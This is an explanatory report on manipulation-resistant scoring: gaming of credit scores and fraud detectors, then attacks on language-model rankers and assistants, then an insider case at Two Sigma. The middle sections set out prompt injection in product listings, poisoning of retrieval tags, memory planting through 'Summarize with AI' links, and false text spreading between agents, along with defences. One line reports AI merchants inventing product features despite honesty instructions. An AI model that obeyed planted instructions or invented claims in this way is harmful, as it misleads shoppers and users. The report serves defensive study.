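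Retraining works better when bigger lies are harder to tell, because people must exaggerate more for the same gain when the weight is smaller, but it can still take a long time. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a rule that people could learn and respond to. Its squared error was 0.27 while behaviour stayed fixed and 3,961 once people responded. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to 626 and then, in later rounds, to 8.4 and 4.4. After 1,000 rounds it was 1.96, about the same as the 1.94 of a rule that anticipated the response from the start. When each round used only the latest data, the rule swung between high and low weights and never settled. They chose this example to show how badly retraining can fail, so it isn't a forecast for a typical lender.

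Anticipating the response is also hard in general. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each state has a value and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their values. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

### How often to check

A lender doesn't have to check every claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add random checks to the game. The price of a lie becomes

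cost of faking + (chance of detection × loss if caught)

where the loss includes the benefit that the applicant was hoping for. If a caught applicant loses only the $600 loan, the lender has to catch at least 92% of lies before a $50 lie stops paying. If being caught costs a further $1,600, perhaps because other lenders hear of it, 25% is enough.

The chance of detection needed to deter a lie falls further when the applicant has an honest way to qualify. Suppose they could qualify by paying off some debt, an inconvenience they value at $200. Lying is then worth only $200 to them instead of $600, so a 7% chance of detection deters it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, the same person fakes an asset report when the chance of detection is 5% and earns a real credential when it is 40%.

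Checks sometimes flag honest people, so more checking isn't always better. In one model, total welfare peaks at the amount of checking that just deters lies. Agents respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties.

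The lender can also skip checking claims that wouldn't affect the outcome. Someone with four late payments fails the invented score at any income, and someone with one late payment and no debt passes at any income. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) tested a similar idea in simulated admissions, where checking only the claims that mattered reduced the number of checks by 36.1%. The reduction fell to 28.6% when 30% of the claims were invalid.

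### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a rule designed to account for manipulation. An app recorded how participants used their phones, much as Kenyan digital lenders do to score borrowers. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app instead paid participants 100 Kenyan shillings (about $1) a week for uploading their data, plus whatever they won in a weekly challenge.

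Some challenges paid people to change a single behaviour, to measure how hard it was to manipulate. One paid 3 shillings for each text message sent, up to 250 shillings. For each US cent of reward, people sent about 25 extra texts a week but called only 0.5 extra people during working hours, so the number of texts is far easier to manipulate.

Other challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned a standard rule or a robust one, and either kept it secret or showed people exactly how it worked and gave them a calculator to try out different behaviour. Both rules used three behaviours. The standard rule for income reduced the payment by 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners sent fewer. The robust rule reduced it by only 0.107 cents per text and kept most of the weight on outgoing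 calls.

The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over three targets: income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Rule | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Once people could see the rule, the robust version's error was 13% lower. For income alone the gap was smaller, $3.66 against $3.87.

This is rare evidence from people with money at stake, but phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the results don't show how a good credit score would perform. The comparison of disclosed rules rests on 468 weekly results, and the measured changes in calls and texts under the disclosed income rule were too noisy to distinguish from zero. A lender would also have to estimate how costly each feature is for its own applicants to manipulate. When the researchers asked 177 people, including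 academics and online workers, to predict the Kenyan costs, their estimates were too low on average but correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. Asking experts may therefore be enough to rank features by cost.

### Training on altered applications

Adversarial training adds altered applications with their correct outcomes to the training data, so that the model learns to score them properly. It doesn't need a measured cost for every behaviour. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tried it on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, with three types of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer.

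They used four attacks, altering only entries they thought applicants could change, such as income, card balances and the loan's purpose. FGSM shifts each changeable number once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that helps the applicant. PGD does the same in 40 small steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise pushes random entries to extreme values, which resembles crude errors more than clever fraud. For mixed training, 20% of the training data came from a combination of the four attacks.

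The table shows AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. Random guessing scores 0.5. PGD results were within 0.003 of FGSM results.

| Model | Training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Logistic regression | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
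| Neural network | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The attacks lowered AUC modestly but caused many more missed defaults. The ordinary transformer caught 76% of bad loans without an attack and 51% under DeepFool. With mixed training, it caught 75% without an attack and 76% under DeepFool. Training on a single attack gave little protection against different ones. Models trained on FGSM or PGD did no better against noise than ordinary models.

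A lender should be suspicious that the mixed transformer scored 0.979 under FGSM, well above its 0.903 on honest applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts entries by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. In the tables, each model also approved the same share of good borrowers with and without the FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks, so those attacks apparently altered only the applications of borrowers who later defaulted. The model may therefore have scored higher because any sign of manipulation identified a bad loan. In practice, many people who exaggerate their income still repay, and applicants who lie choose their own amounts rather than applying a fixed shift.

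The false inputs may also be unrealistically large. FGSM and PGD could change a number by 10% of its range, and incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. Unless data cleaning removed the highest incomes, an applicant's income could be misstated by about $870,000. The DeepFool results are probably a better guide because DeepFool looks for small changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully represent verification or borrowers' incentives.

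### Fraud detectors and tree models

Many banks and payment companies use ensembles of decision trees, which add up the answers of many small flowcharts. XGBoost is a popular program for building them. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed on images of digits that two common types of tree ensemble were extremely easy to evade. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) reported a 99% attack success rate against both XGBoost and a neural network.

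Such success rates depend heavily on which changes the attack may make. In *FraudBench* (2026), Zeng, Bi and colleagues ran the same attack on neural networks under different rules. They counted a success only if the altered record changed the model's decision and was still valid.

On Lending Club data, an attack that ignored the rules for a valid loan averaged 3.7 valid successes over three runs. Most of its altered loans had an instalment that didn't match the amount, rate and term, so a simple check would reject them. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only the entries a borrower controls, it averaged 2,832.3 valid successes, or about a tenth of the loans in the test. A test that used only the first attack and filtered out its invalid results would have made the model look almost perfectly safe.

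Online card payments gave the opposite result. An attack that kept records valid succeeded 93.7 times on average, but only 4.3 times once the researchers stopped it from changing entries that the fraudster couldn't control. The payment model relied mostly on information held by the institution. A score is much safer when the applicant can't change its most useful features.

Adversarial training was again the best defence for the neural networks. Zeng and colleagues scored each model on how well it ranked bad loans at the top, where a random order scores about 0.20 on the Lending Club data. The realistic attack cut the score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training brought it back up to 0.316. Clipping extreme values, a common safeguard, left the score at 0.105, and on simulated card payments it made the results worse.

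It remains unclear whether tree models are safer than neural networks. Zeng and colleagues' realistic attack doesn't work on trees, so they used one that needs only the model's outputs and ignores the rules for valid records. On the loan data, it flipped about 290 of XGBoost's decisions and 2,797 of the neural network's. On the online payment data, XGBoost ranked last of three models before they removed invalid records, but first after they removed them.

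Kireev and colleagues attacked boosted trees and two other kinds of model, putting realistic prices on changes to the inputs. On the same online payment data, they let a fraudster change the card type, email domain and device. On average across the three kinds of model, the fraudster fooled the model in 45% of cases with a budget of $10 per payment, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.

Chen and colleagues train decision trees using an analyst's ratings of how hard each feature is to raise and to lower. For each possible split, such as "income below $45,000", the program finds the training examples that could easily cross the line and puts them on whichever side makes the split perform worst. It then picks the split that still performs best. On a detector of spam links on Twitter, this made evasion 10.6 times as hard as for an ordinary model. Training against stronger assumed attackers generally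 reduced accuracy and raised false alarms, and did not always make the model more robust.

### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | Effect on a false claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the input | Makes the lie expensive | Costs time and money, and some facts have no independent record |
| Drop the feature | Makes the lie useless | Loses whatever the feature reveals about honest people |
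| Cap the feature | Limits what a lie can gain | Treats everyone above the cap alike |
| Monotone constraint | Blocks odd routes to a better score | Leaves ordinary exaggeration alone |
| Train against costed changes | Forces larger or dearer lies | Depends on good estimates of cost |
| Raise the threshold | Puts some liars out of reach | Refuses or burdens honest applicants |

Dropping features lowers accuracy much more for some tasks than for others. Kireev and colleagues removed every feature they assumed an attacker could change. Accuracy on Twitter bots barely moved, from 77.5% to 77.3%, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, not far above guessing. They had assumed that applicants could change 28 of the 33 home-loan features, which left only five for the model to use.

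A monotone constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. More late payments can then never improve someone's score, even if the training data contain an accidental pattern that suggests they should. The constraint helps most when the attacker's easiest change is in a direction that can't improve the score. For instance, removing a digital signature from a program could never make it look safer. But a higher income should improve a credit score, so the constraint doesn't stop the applicant who falsely claims an income of $46,000.

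Training a model to resist changes within an attacker's budget works badly when the defender misjudges how much the attacker will spend. Kireev and colleagues found that an attacker with $1,000 made a large profit against a model trained for a $10 budget. Assuming the same budget for every case also worked badly on home loans, and for some models it raised the profits of attackers who spent more on the most valuable loans. Setting each budget according to what the attacker stood to gain protected against both these attackers and those with the same budget for every loan.

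A lender would probably do best to verify the few features that decide most cases first, then cap the ones it hasn't verified, and then use adversarial training for what remains. Verification and caps work well together. If the invented lender counts unverified income only up to $45,000, the $40,000 earner can't get a loan by overstating their income, because their risk stays just above 35%. An applicant who really earns $50,000 can still qualify by sending a payslip.

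### Who pays for a stricter score

Raising the threshold seems to cost the lender nothing because other people pay for it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified. Suppose people can pay $30 a point to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and a loan is worth $600 to them. They will pay for up to 20 points. With a threshold of 50, anyone who started above 30 can get a loan. With a threshold of 70, only people who started above 50 can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

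However, every qualified applicant who scores between 50 and 70 now has to buy points to get what they already deserved. If qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, 40% of them have to buy points, at an average of $300 each. That averages $120 across all qualified applicants. If the lender could instead verify the inputs with paperwork that cost each applicant $20, qualified applicants would pay $100 less on average.

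Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average the social burden. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, a lender that becomes more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming also increases the burden on qualified people. Among the thresholds a sensible lender would consider, the best one for the lender therefore places the largest burden on qualified people.

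The burden is also uneven. If members of another group have to pay $60 a point, they can afford only 10 points, so those who score between 50 and 60 no longer get the loan even though they are qualified. Milli and colleagues found that a stricter rule can widen such gaps, and illustrated this with FICO credit scores. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) examined about 116,000 scores of White Americans and 16,000 of Black Americans, and found that ordinary classifiers imposed higher costs of manipulation on the Black group. Separate thresholds could close the gap, but US law generally forbids lenders from setting them by race.

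People who work for cash or for several employers probably find it hardest to document their income, so a lender that demands payslips needs to give them another way to prove what they earn.

### Secrecy and the duty to explain

Many lenders keep their models secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the lender directly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this effect the price of opacity. Suppose the lender sets its threshold at 70 and expects qualified people to raise their scores to reach it. If they wrongly believe the threshold is 65, they stop there. The lender then refuses all the qualified people who started between 50 and 70, including those who raised their scores.

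Disclosing a scoring rule also raises its error. In Kenya, showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 8%, which Björkegren and colleagues report as the effect of transparency. But that figure includes the gain from switching to the robust rule, which did better than the standard one when both were secret. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 13% compared with keeping it secret.

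Lenders often can't keep their scoring completely secret, because the law in many places requires them to give reasons for a refusal. An applicant given a reason such as "debt too high for your income" learns what to lie about, though not the formula. How much that matters depends on whether the lender checks the applicant's figures. If it accepts any stated income, the explanation helps the applicant reach a stated income of $46,000. If it verifies income and gets the debt figure from a credit bureau, the applicant can still use the explanation to qualify honestly, in this case by paying off about $2,200 of debt.

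The lender should also announce that it checks applications and what happens to people it catches giving false information, because a penalty can't deter people who don't know about it. It can still keep secret which applications it will check at random.

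## Models that read text written by interested parties

A loan applicant can usually falsify only a few entries on a form, but when a language model ranks products, each seller writes whole paragraphs of the model's input. A search tool typically selects a few dozen items, and the model then reads their descriptions, reviews or web pages and ranks them. The model receives the shop's instructions and the sellers' text as one stream of words, so it may follow a sentence in the sellers' text as if it were an instruction from the shop.

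The kettle seller could use such text in several ways.

| Method | What the seller does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wording | Adds "recommended by experts" to the listing | While the listing is up |
| Hidden instruction | Adds an order to rank this kettle first, where shoppers won't notice it | While the listing is up |
| Altered metadata | Changes the tags or description that the search tool uses to find items | Until someone corrects the record |
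| Planted memory | Gets a shopper's assistant to store a note that this brand is the best | Until someone deletes the note |

None of these attacks requires fake accounts or changes the model's parameters, unlike the fake histories that poison a generative recommender's training. A filter that checks user behaviour will therefore miss them, as the *VENOMREC* experiment showed.

### What one sentence is worth

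Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of persuasive text as an amount of money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Each product came first equally often and got the sentence equally often. The study ran 113,472 trials.

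The table shows the price premium that each sentence could offset for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% |
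| A neutral sentence | 2.0% | 0 or less | 0% |

In GPT-4o's choices, the claim of 10,000 customers offset a price increase of about $17 on a $130 pair. At equal prices, the model almost always chose the product with that claim, but it also almost always chose a product with one extra neutral sentence. A test without the price increase would have missed the sixfold difference between the two effects.

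The premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price, so they don't rank the models by how easily such claims sway them. A premium isn't always a mistake, because a careful shopper might use a true claim about sales. But GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for a pair described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both sentences state the same fact.

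Longer arguments can raise an item's rank further. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a program that repeatedly rewrote text added to a listing until the item ranked first or five attempts had passed. Without the added text, GPT-4o mini put the item in the top three for 16.5% of searches. Step-by-step arguments raised this to 47.0%, and invented testimonials raised it to 66.7%. One testimonial moved a car part from tenth place to first by describing how rival brands had failed.

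### Instructions inside a document

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, added a direct instruction to a document that the model had rejected, then asked the model to choose again. They tested two kinds of instruction: one to name the document as the most relevant, and one that redefined "relevant".

When the model chose between two documents, the first kind of order worked 100% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and 99% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini. The second kind worked almost as often or more often. Larger models were generally easier to hijack, with some exceptions. The orders worked only about 3% of the time against two Flan-T5 models, which have an older design. These models process the whole input in both directions before generating any text, which may weaken an order at the end.

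In a more realistic test, each model reranked 100 search results. Adding an instruction to the end of the irrelevant documents cut Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG from 0.73 to 0.07. Plain keyword search scored 0.51, so the shop would have done far better without the language model. However, this attack altered every irrelevant document, whereas the kettle seller controls only one listing.

### Altered tags in a retrieval store

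A retrieval store holds each item's text along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search tool fetches the items whose embeddings are closest to the user's interests. Someone who changes the text can therefore affect which items the language model receives.

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tried to demote popular films and promote obscure ones by changing only their tags. They used MovieLens data with 365 users, 3,079 films and 16,823 ratings. To make a popular film look obscure, the attack scores each possible tag as

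ln(tag's share among obscure films ÷ its share among popular films) × similarity to the film

and picks the tags with the highest scores. If a tag makes up 2% of the tags on obscure films and 0.5% on popular ones, the logarithm is 1.39. With a similarity of 0.6, the tag scores 0.83. For an obscure film, the two shares change places.

The table shows how often recommendations matched users' actual choices (the hit rate) after a language model reordered the retrieved films. The researchers ran the attack on the original data, then again after using GPT-3.5 to write descriptions and generating tags from them.

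| Data | Attack | Popular films | Obscure films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| Original | One tag per film | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| With generated text | None | 35.9% | 9.1% |
| With generated text | One tag per film | 17.2% | 3.0% |

The attack demoted popular films but failed to promote obscure ones. Using one pool of tags for all films backfired on the original data, raising the popular films' hit rate to between 35.9% and 40.6%.

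Nazary and colleagues suggest that generated text is a partial defence, mainly because films of middling popularity held up well. The table suggests the opposite for popular films, whose hit rate was halved by the attack once the data included generated text. The numbers are also small. All the rates are consistent with groups of 192 cases for popular films and 66 for obscure ones, so the drop from 7.6% to 3.0% for obscure films would be from five hits to two. The study therefore gives little encouragement to a seller who wants to be found. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the method from tags to whole descriptions.

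### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to write to that memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button links to an assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt that is already filled in when the assistant opens. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by another instruction, for example to remember the company as a trusted source.

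Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind (their summary gives "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All came from real businesses, not criminal gangs, and all tried to influence future conversations. The most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of advertising copy. One came from a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, such as the CiteMET software package, that make the buttons easy to add.

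The report shows that companies tried this, but not how often it worked. It gives no count of clicks, stored notes or changed recommendations, and its story of a finance chief who spends millions on a biased recommendation is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. The sample came from email, so it can't show what share of websites have such buttons.

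Low success rates may not deter companies. A plug-in costs almost nothing, so by the inequality for fake accounts, a few extra customers would cover its cost unless the company risked a penalty. Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business".

### False text that spreads between agents

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item its own AI agent. For example, in a film recommender, a user's agent evaluates a few films and then updates its notes about the user's tastes, and the films' descriptions change too. A false statement in one film's description can enter a user's notes and spread from there to the descriptions of other films.

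Hu, Xie and colleagues at Amazon and Oxford measured this spread in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026). They used 100 MovieLens users and between 50 and 200 films, and put a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents under the attacker's control. Those agents promoted an out-of-place idea, such as an obscure artistic genre. After each round, the researchers used another language model to check how many honest agents had picked it up.

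These results are for 100 films, with each user agent considering two films per round.

| Attack | Defence | Honest user agents affected | Honest film agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions and descriptions | None | 32.2% | 62.5% |
| False instructions and descriptions | G-Safeguard | 5.9% | 47.4% |
| Text planted in well-connected films | None | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| Text planted in well-connected films | T-Guard | 50.0% | 52.6% |

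G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples to recognise attackers, then stops them from passing on text. It protected user agents well but film agents much less. When each user agent considered only one film per round, slightly more film agents were affected with the defence (59.9%) than without it (56.6%). T-Guard traces text from suspicious agents and restricts what that text can change in memory.

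The other two defences had mixed results. BlindGuard looks for unusual agents without needing labelled examples of attackers. It hardly helped films except in the smallest catalogue. M-Guard warns agents about attacks and closely watches the most important agents. It helped users more when the catalogue was small.

Rewording the notes after each round corrected garbled spelling but kept false statements, so summarising text before storing it is not enough. Newer language models were harder to influence, perhaps because later honest exchanges led them to drop the false idea. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how the defences affected recommendation quality or test attackers who knew about them. An idea in an agent's notes also doesn't necessarily lead to a product being recommended.

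### Turning text into checked attributes

A shop can keep raw reviews away from the ranking model. Sieve, a method from *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026), extracts claims about specific features, such as battery life, and discards general praise. It then merges equivalent claims and records only whether each one appears, so 100 reviews that make the same claim about the battery count the same as one.

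Hou and colleagues tested Sieve on 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They added text to the reviews of the product that the model ranked last. With Sieve in place, adding empty praise to every review raised the product only two places. Invented claims about features raised it further. The table shows how many places the product rose with GPT-5.5.

| Share of reviews altered | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Sieve |
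|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 25 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 37 | 14 |

Sieve limits how much a false claim gains from repetition, but doesn't check whether claims are true. Because it ignores repetition, one invented complaint about a rival's kettle gets the same weight as 100 genuine ones, which could make it easier to get the kettle demoted.

The shop therefore needs to check claims against something the seller doesn't write. It can compare "best-selling" with its own sales data and "1.7 litres" with a measurement of a sample. *Toolflation* (2026) applies this approach to software tools that AI agents choose between, comparing each seller's claims with what the tool returns when it runs. Shops will probably need such checks more as sellers use AI to write their listings. *Toolflation* cites an experiment in which AI merchants told to beat a rival invented product features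 even when they were also told to be honest. The shop can't test some claims, such as "elegant", and should remove them from the ranking model's input.

### Scoring items separately

If the model reads and scores one listing at a time, the text in that listing can't directly lower a rival's score. Suppose three kettles deserve 8, 7 and 5 out of 10. If the model ranks them together, the third seller can include an instruction to ignore the other two. That instruction can't change the 8 or the 7 when the model scores each listing separately.

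When the model scores each listing separately, the seller can still ask for a 10, and if the model follows that instruction, the kettle will rank first. Yin and colleagues left separate scoring out of their tests because their attacks target comparisons, so they didn't measure how much it would help. It also takes one model call per item, and the model may score too coarsely to separate similar products. Its clearest advantage is that the shop gets a number for each listing, which makes a suspicious jump in score easier to spot.

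### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues have a language model rate each listing for five persuasive techniques, including appeals to authority and attacks on rivals. If any rating is high enough, the shop moves the item to the bottom. This method caught 89.6% of the step-by-step arguments and 96.2% of the testimonials, but it also flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,200 listings in a shop with 100,000 honest ones.

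The detector rarely catches text that doesn't contain an argument. It caught only one of 120 listings that claimed to suit every imaginable user, and fewer than 3% of those with invented statistics. Wang and colleagues describe other detectors that look for signs of altered text, but these may also flag honest sellers who use AI to rewrite their listings.

A simpler defence is to tell the ranking model to mark down manipulative text. In *E-GEO* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude flagged most attacks when given this instruction, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini missed more. When attackers optimised their text against the instruction, it became more careful and factual-sounding. That is an improvement if the facts are true, but if they are false, the attacker has learnt to write the kind of claim that Sieve accepts.

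### Protecting the assistant's memory

Outside text should not be able to change an assistant's memory. Microsoft separates the user's instructions from web pages and documents, which prevents instructions hidden in a page from doing this. The summary buttons are harder to deal with because clicking one puts its prompt in the box where the user normally types. The assistant has to treat any prompt that came from a link as outside text, even though the user clicked the link.

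Commenters on Schneier's post suggested opening such links in a temporary session that saves nothing. Alternatively, the assistant could show the user the exact note and ask before storing it. People often approve such requests without reading them, so the temporary session seems the safer default.

Users should also be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored. Copilot has a page for this, but Microsoft acknowledges that people may not know how to check. A stored note that some website is a trusted source looks harmless unless it is shown with its date and the link that created it. Companies can search their email for links to assistants that contain words like "remember" or "trusted source", although attackers can use other words.

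### Replacing the seller's text with a neutral version

A shop can measure how much a listing's wording affects its ranking by restating the same facts neutrally and ranking the items again. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) has a good design to follow. It shows an AI shopper eight items in each of 200 trials, shuffling their positions every time and changing only one product's description.

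Suppose the kettle seller's listing reads: "Experts agree this is the only kettle worth buying. Unlike flimsy rivals, it boils 1.7 litres in four minutes and has a two-year guarantee." The neutral version is "Capacity 1.7 litres. Boils in four minutes. Two-year guarantee." A second person should check that no facts were lost or added. The neutral version should also include any claim about sales or expert reviews that the shop can confirm. Facts that sellers can phrase in two ways, such as return rates, need one standard form for every listing.

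In an invented result, the kettle's average position is 2.1 with the seller's text and 4.6 with the neutral text, so the wording is worth 2.5 places. If positions vary between trials with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of that difference is

1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.15

which rules out chance. But any rewrite can move a product a little. Buecheler and colleagues found that twelve truthful rewrites of one description were worth anything from 2.3% to 8.0% of the price. The shop should therefore try several neutral versions and run the same test on the other seven kettles. If none of those moves by more than 0.9 places, 2.5 is suspicious.

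The check can't detect a benefit from the seller's text if the kettle ranks first with both that text and the neutral version. The shop can then raise the kettle's price in the test until it loses first place, and see whether it stays first through a larger increase with the seller's text. The check also misses false claims, because the neutral version repeats them. If the seller's text gives the wrong capacity for the kettle, both versions will mislead the model. If a language model writes the neutral version, a hidden instruction in the seller's text may manipulate that model too, so the shop should compare the facts with its own records.

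Ranking every product from neutral text would turn the check into a defence, but honest sellers would lose some of their places. When Yu and colleagues did this, it blocked 98 of the 105 attacks that had succeeded without it and pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three. In a separate test, neutral rewriting pushed out 30 of the 44 listings that had reached the top three after legitimate improvements to their style. A shop could limit that damage by testing only the listings that have risen fastest and using the neutral text only for those that fail.

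## Controlling employees and owners who can change the model

Some employees can directly manipulate a model that outsiders try to influence by other means, such as a seller hiding instructions in a product listing. Someone with write access can change one stored number and alter every decision that depends on it.

### Protected code and open parameters

The best-documented case is that of Two Sigma, a New York firm that trades on the forecasts of many models. According to a January 2025 settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Two Sigma kept its models' code in a protected file but kept some models' parameters in a database that many employees could change. Someone could therefore change how a model behaved after it passed review, without touching its code.

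| Date | What the order describes |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Staff have already identified the open database as a weakness |
| November 2021 | A modeller starts changing "decorrelation" parameters in live models, eventually 14 of them |
| June 2022 | Two Sigma introduces a ticket system for parameter changes, but the people who carry out the requests don't review them |
| August 2023 | The changes end, after Two Sigma begins monitoring parameters and finds them |

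Some Two Sigma funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others about $165 million less. The gains and losses fell on different investors, and Two Sigma repaid the clients who had lost money. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* reports that when Two Sigma first told clients in October 2023, it put the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the funds that gained were the ones in which employees had invested.

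Two Sigma's two advisory firms paid penalties of $45 million each and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Two Sigma said it had reported the problem itself and had since improved its procedures and oversight (InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*). At the time, companies that settled on those terms also had to promise not to deny the findings in public. The SEC has since said it won't try to reopen settlements if companies break that promise (Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026), so Two Sigma could now publicly dispute the order at little risk.

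### What a decorrelation parameter does

Two Sigma wanted each new model to add something that its existing models lacked. A decorrelation parameter controls how much of the existing models' forecasts a new model removes from its own. A simplified version, invented here for illustration, is

output = *f* − *δ* × *b* × *g*

where *f* is the new model's raw forecast, *g* is the combined forecast of the existing models, *b* measures how closely *f* follows *g*, and *δ* is the decorrelation parameter.

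Suppose *f* = 0.8*g* + 0.6*u*, where *u* is new information unrelated to *g*, and *g* and *u* each have a standard deviation of 1. Then *b* is 0.8.

| *δ* | Output | Correlation with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6*u* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4*g* + 0.6*u* | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.8*g* + 0.6*u* | 0.8 |

The firm approves the model with *δ* = 1, rescales its output to a standard deviation of 1 and adds it to *g*. The sum, *g* + *u*, has a standard deviation of 1.41. If somebody then sets *δ* to 0 and the rescaled output becomes 0.8*g* + 0.6*u*, the sum becomes 1.8*g* + 0.6*u*, and its standard deviation rises to 1.90. If the firm trades in proportion to the sum, its typical position is 34% larger than intended, and the old forecast, *g*, accounts for 90% of the variation instead of half. The firm has nearly doubled its bet on the old forecast while believing that it has spread its bets over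 two sources of information.

The altered model also looks much better than the approved one when each is tested on its own. If *g* has a correlation of 0.05 with later returns and *u* has one of 0.01, the approved model's correlation is 0.01 and the altered model's is 0.046. The altered model seems nearly five times as good at predicting returns only because it copies forecasts that the firm already had.

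### The charges against Jian Wu

The order settled only the case against the firm. On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, and prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The next two paragraphs describe allegations.

According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models so that they effectively replicated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm they were unique. The firm then bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. Stempel reports for Reuters that Two Sigma used Wu's models more heavily because it believed they were different enough from the rest, and that employees began to uncover the scheme in 2023 when they noticed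 unexpectedly high correlations.

In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also allege that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after approval, and that Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm found out. They put the inflated pay at about $23 million.

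Wu gave a different account in a court petition filed in December 2023, before the charges. Wu said that researchers regularly changed their own models without approval to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency, and that no formal policy required approval. According to Wu, other people decided whether to use the models and how much weight to give them, and any losses were due to Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls". Wu filed the petition to get the names of people who had spoken to investors and journalists, in order to claim defamation. Two Sigma called that claim frivolous.

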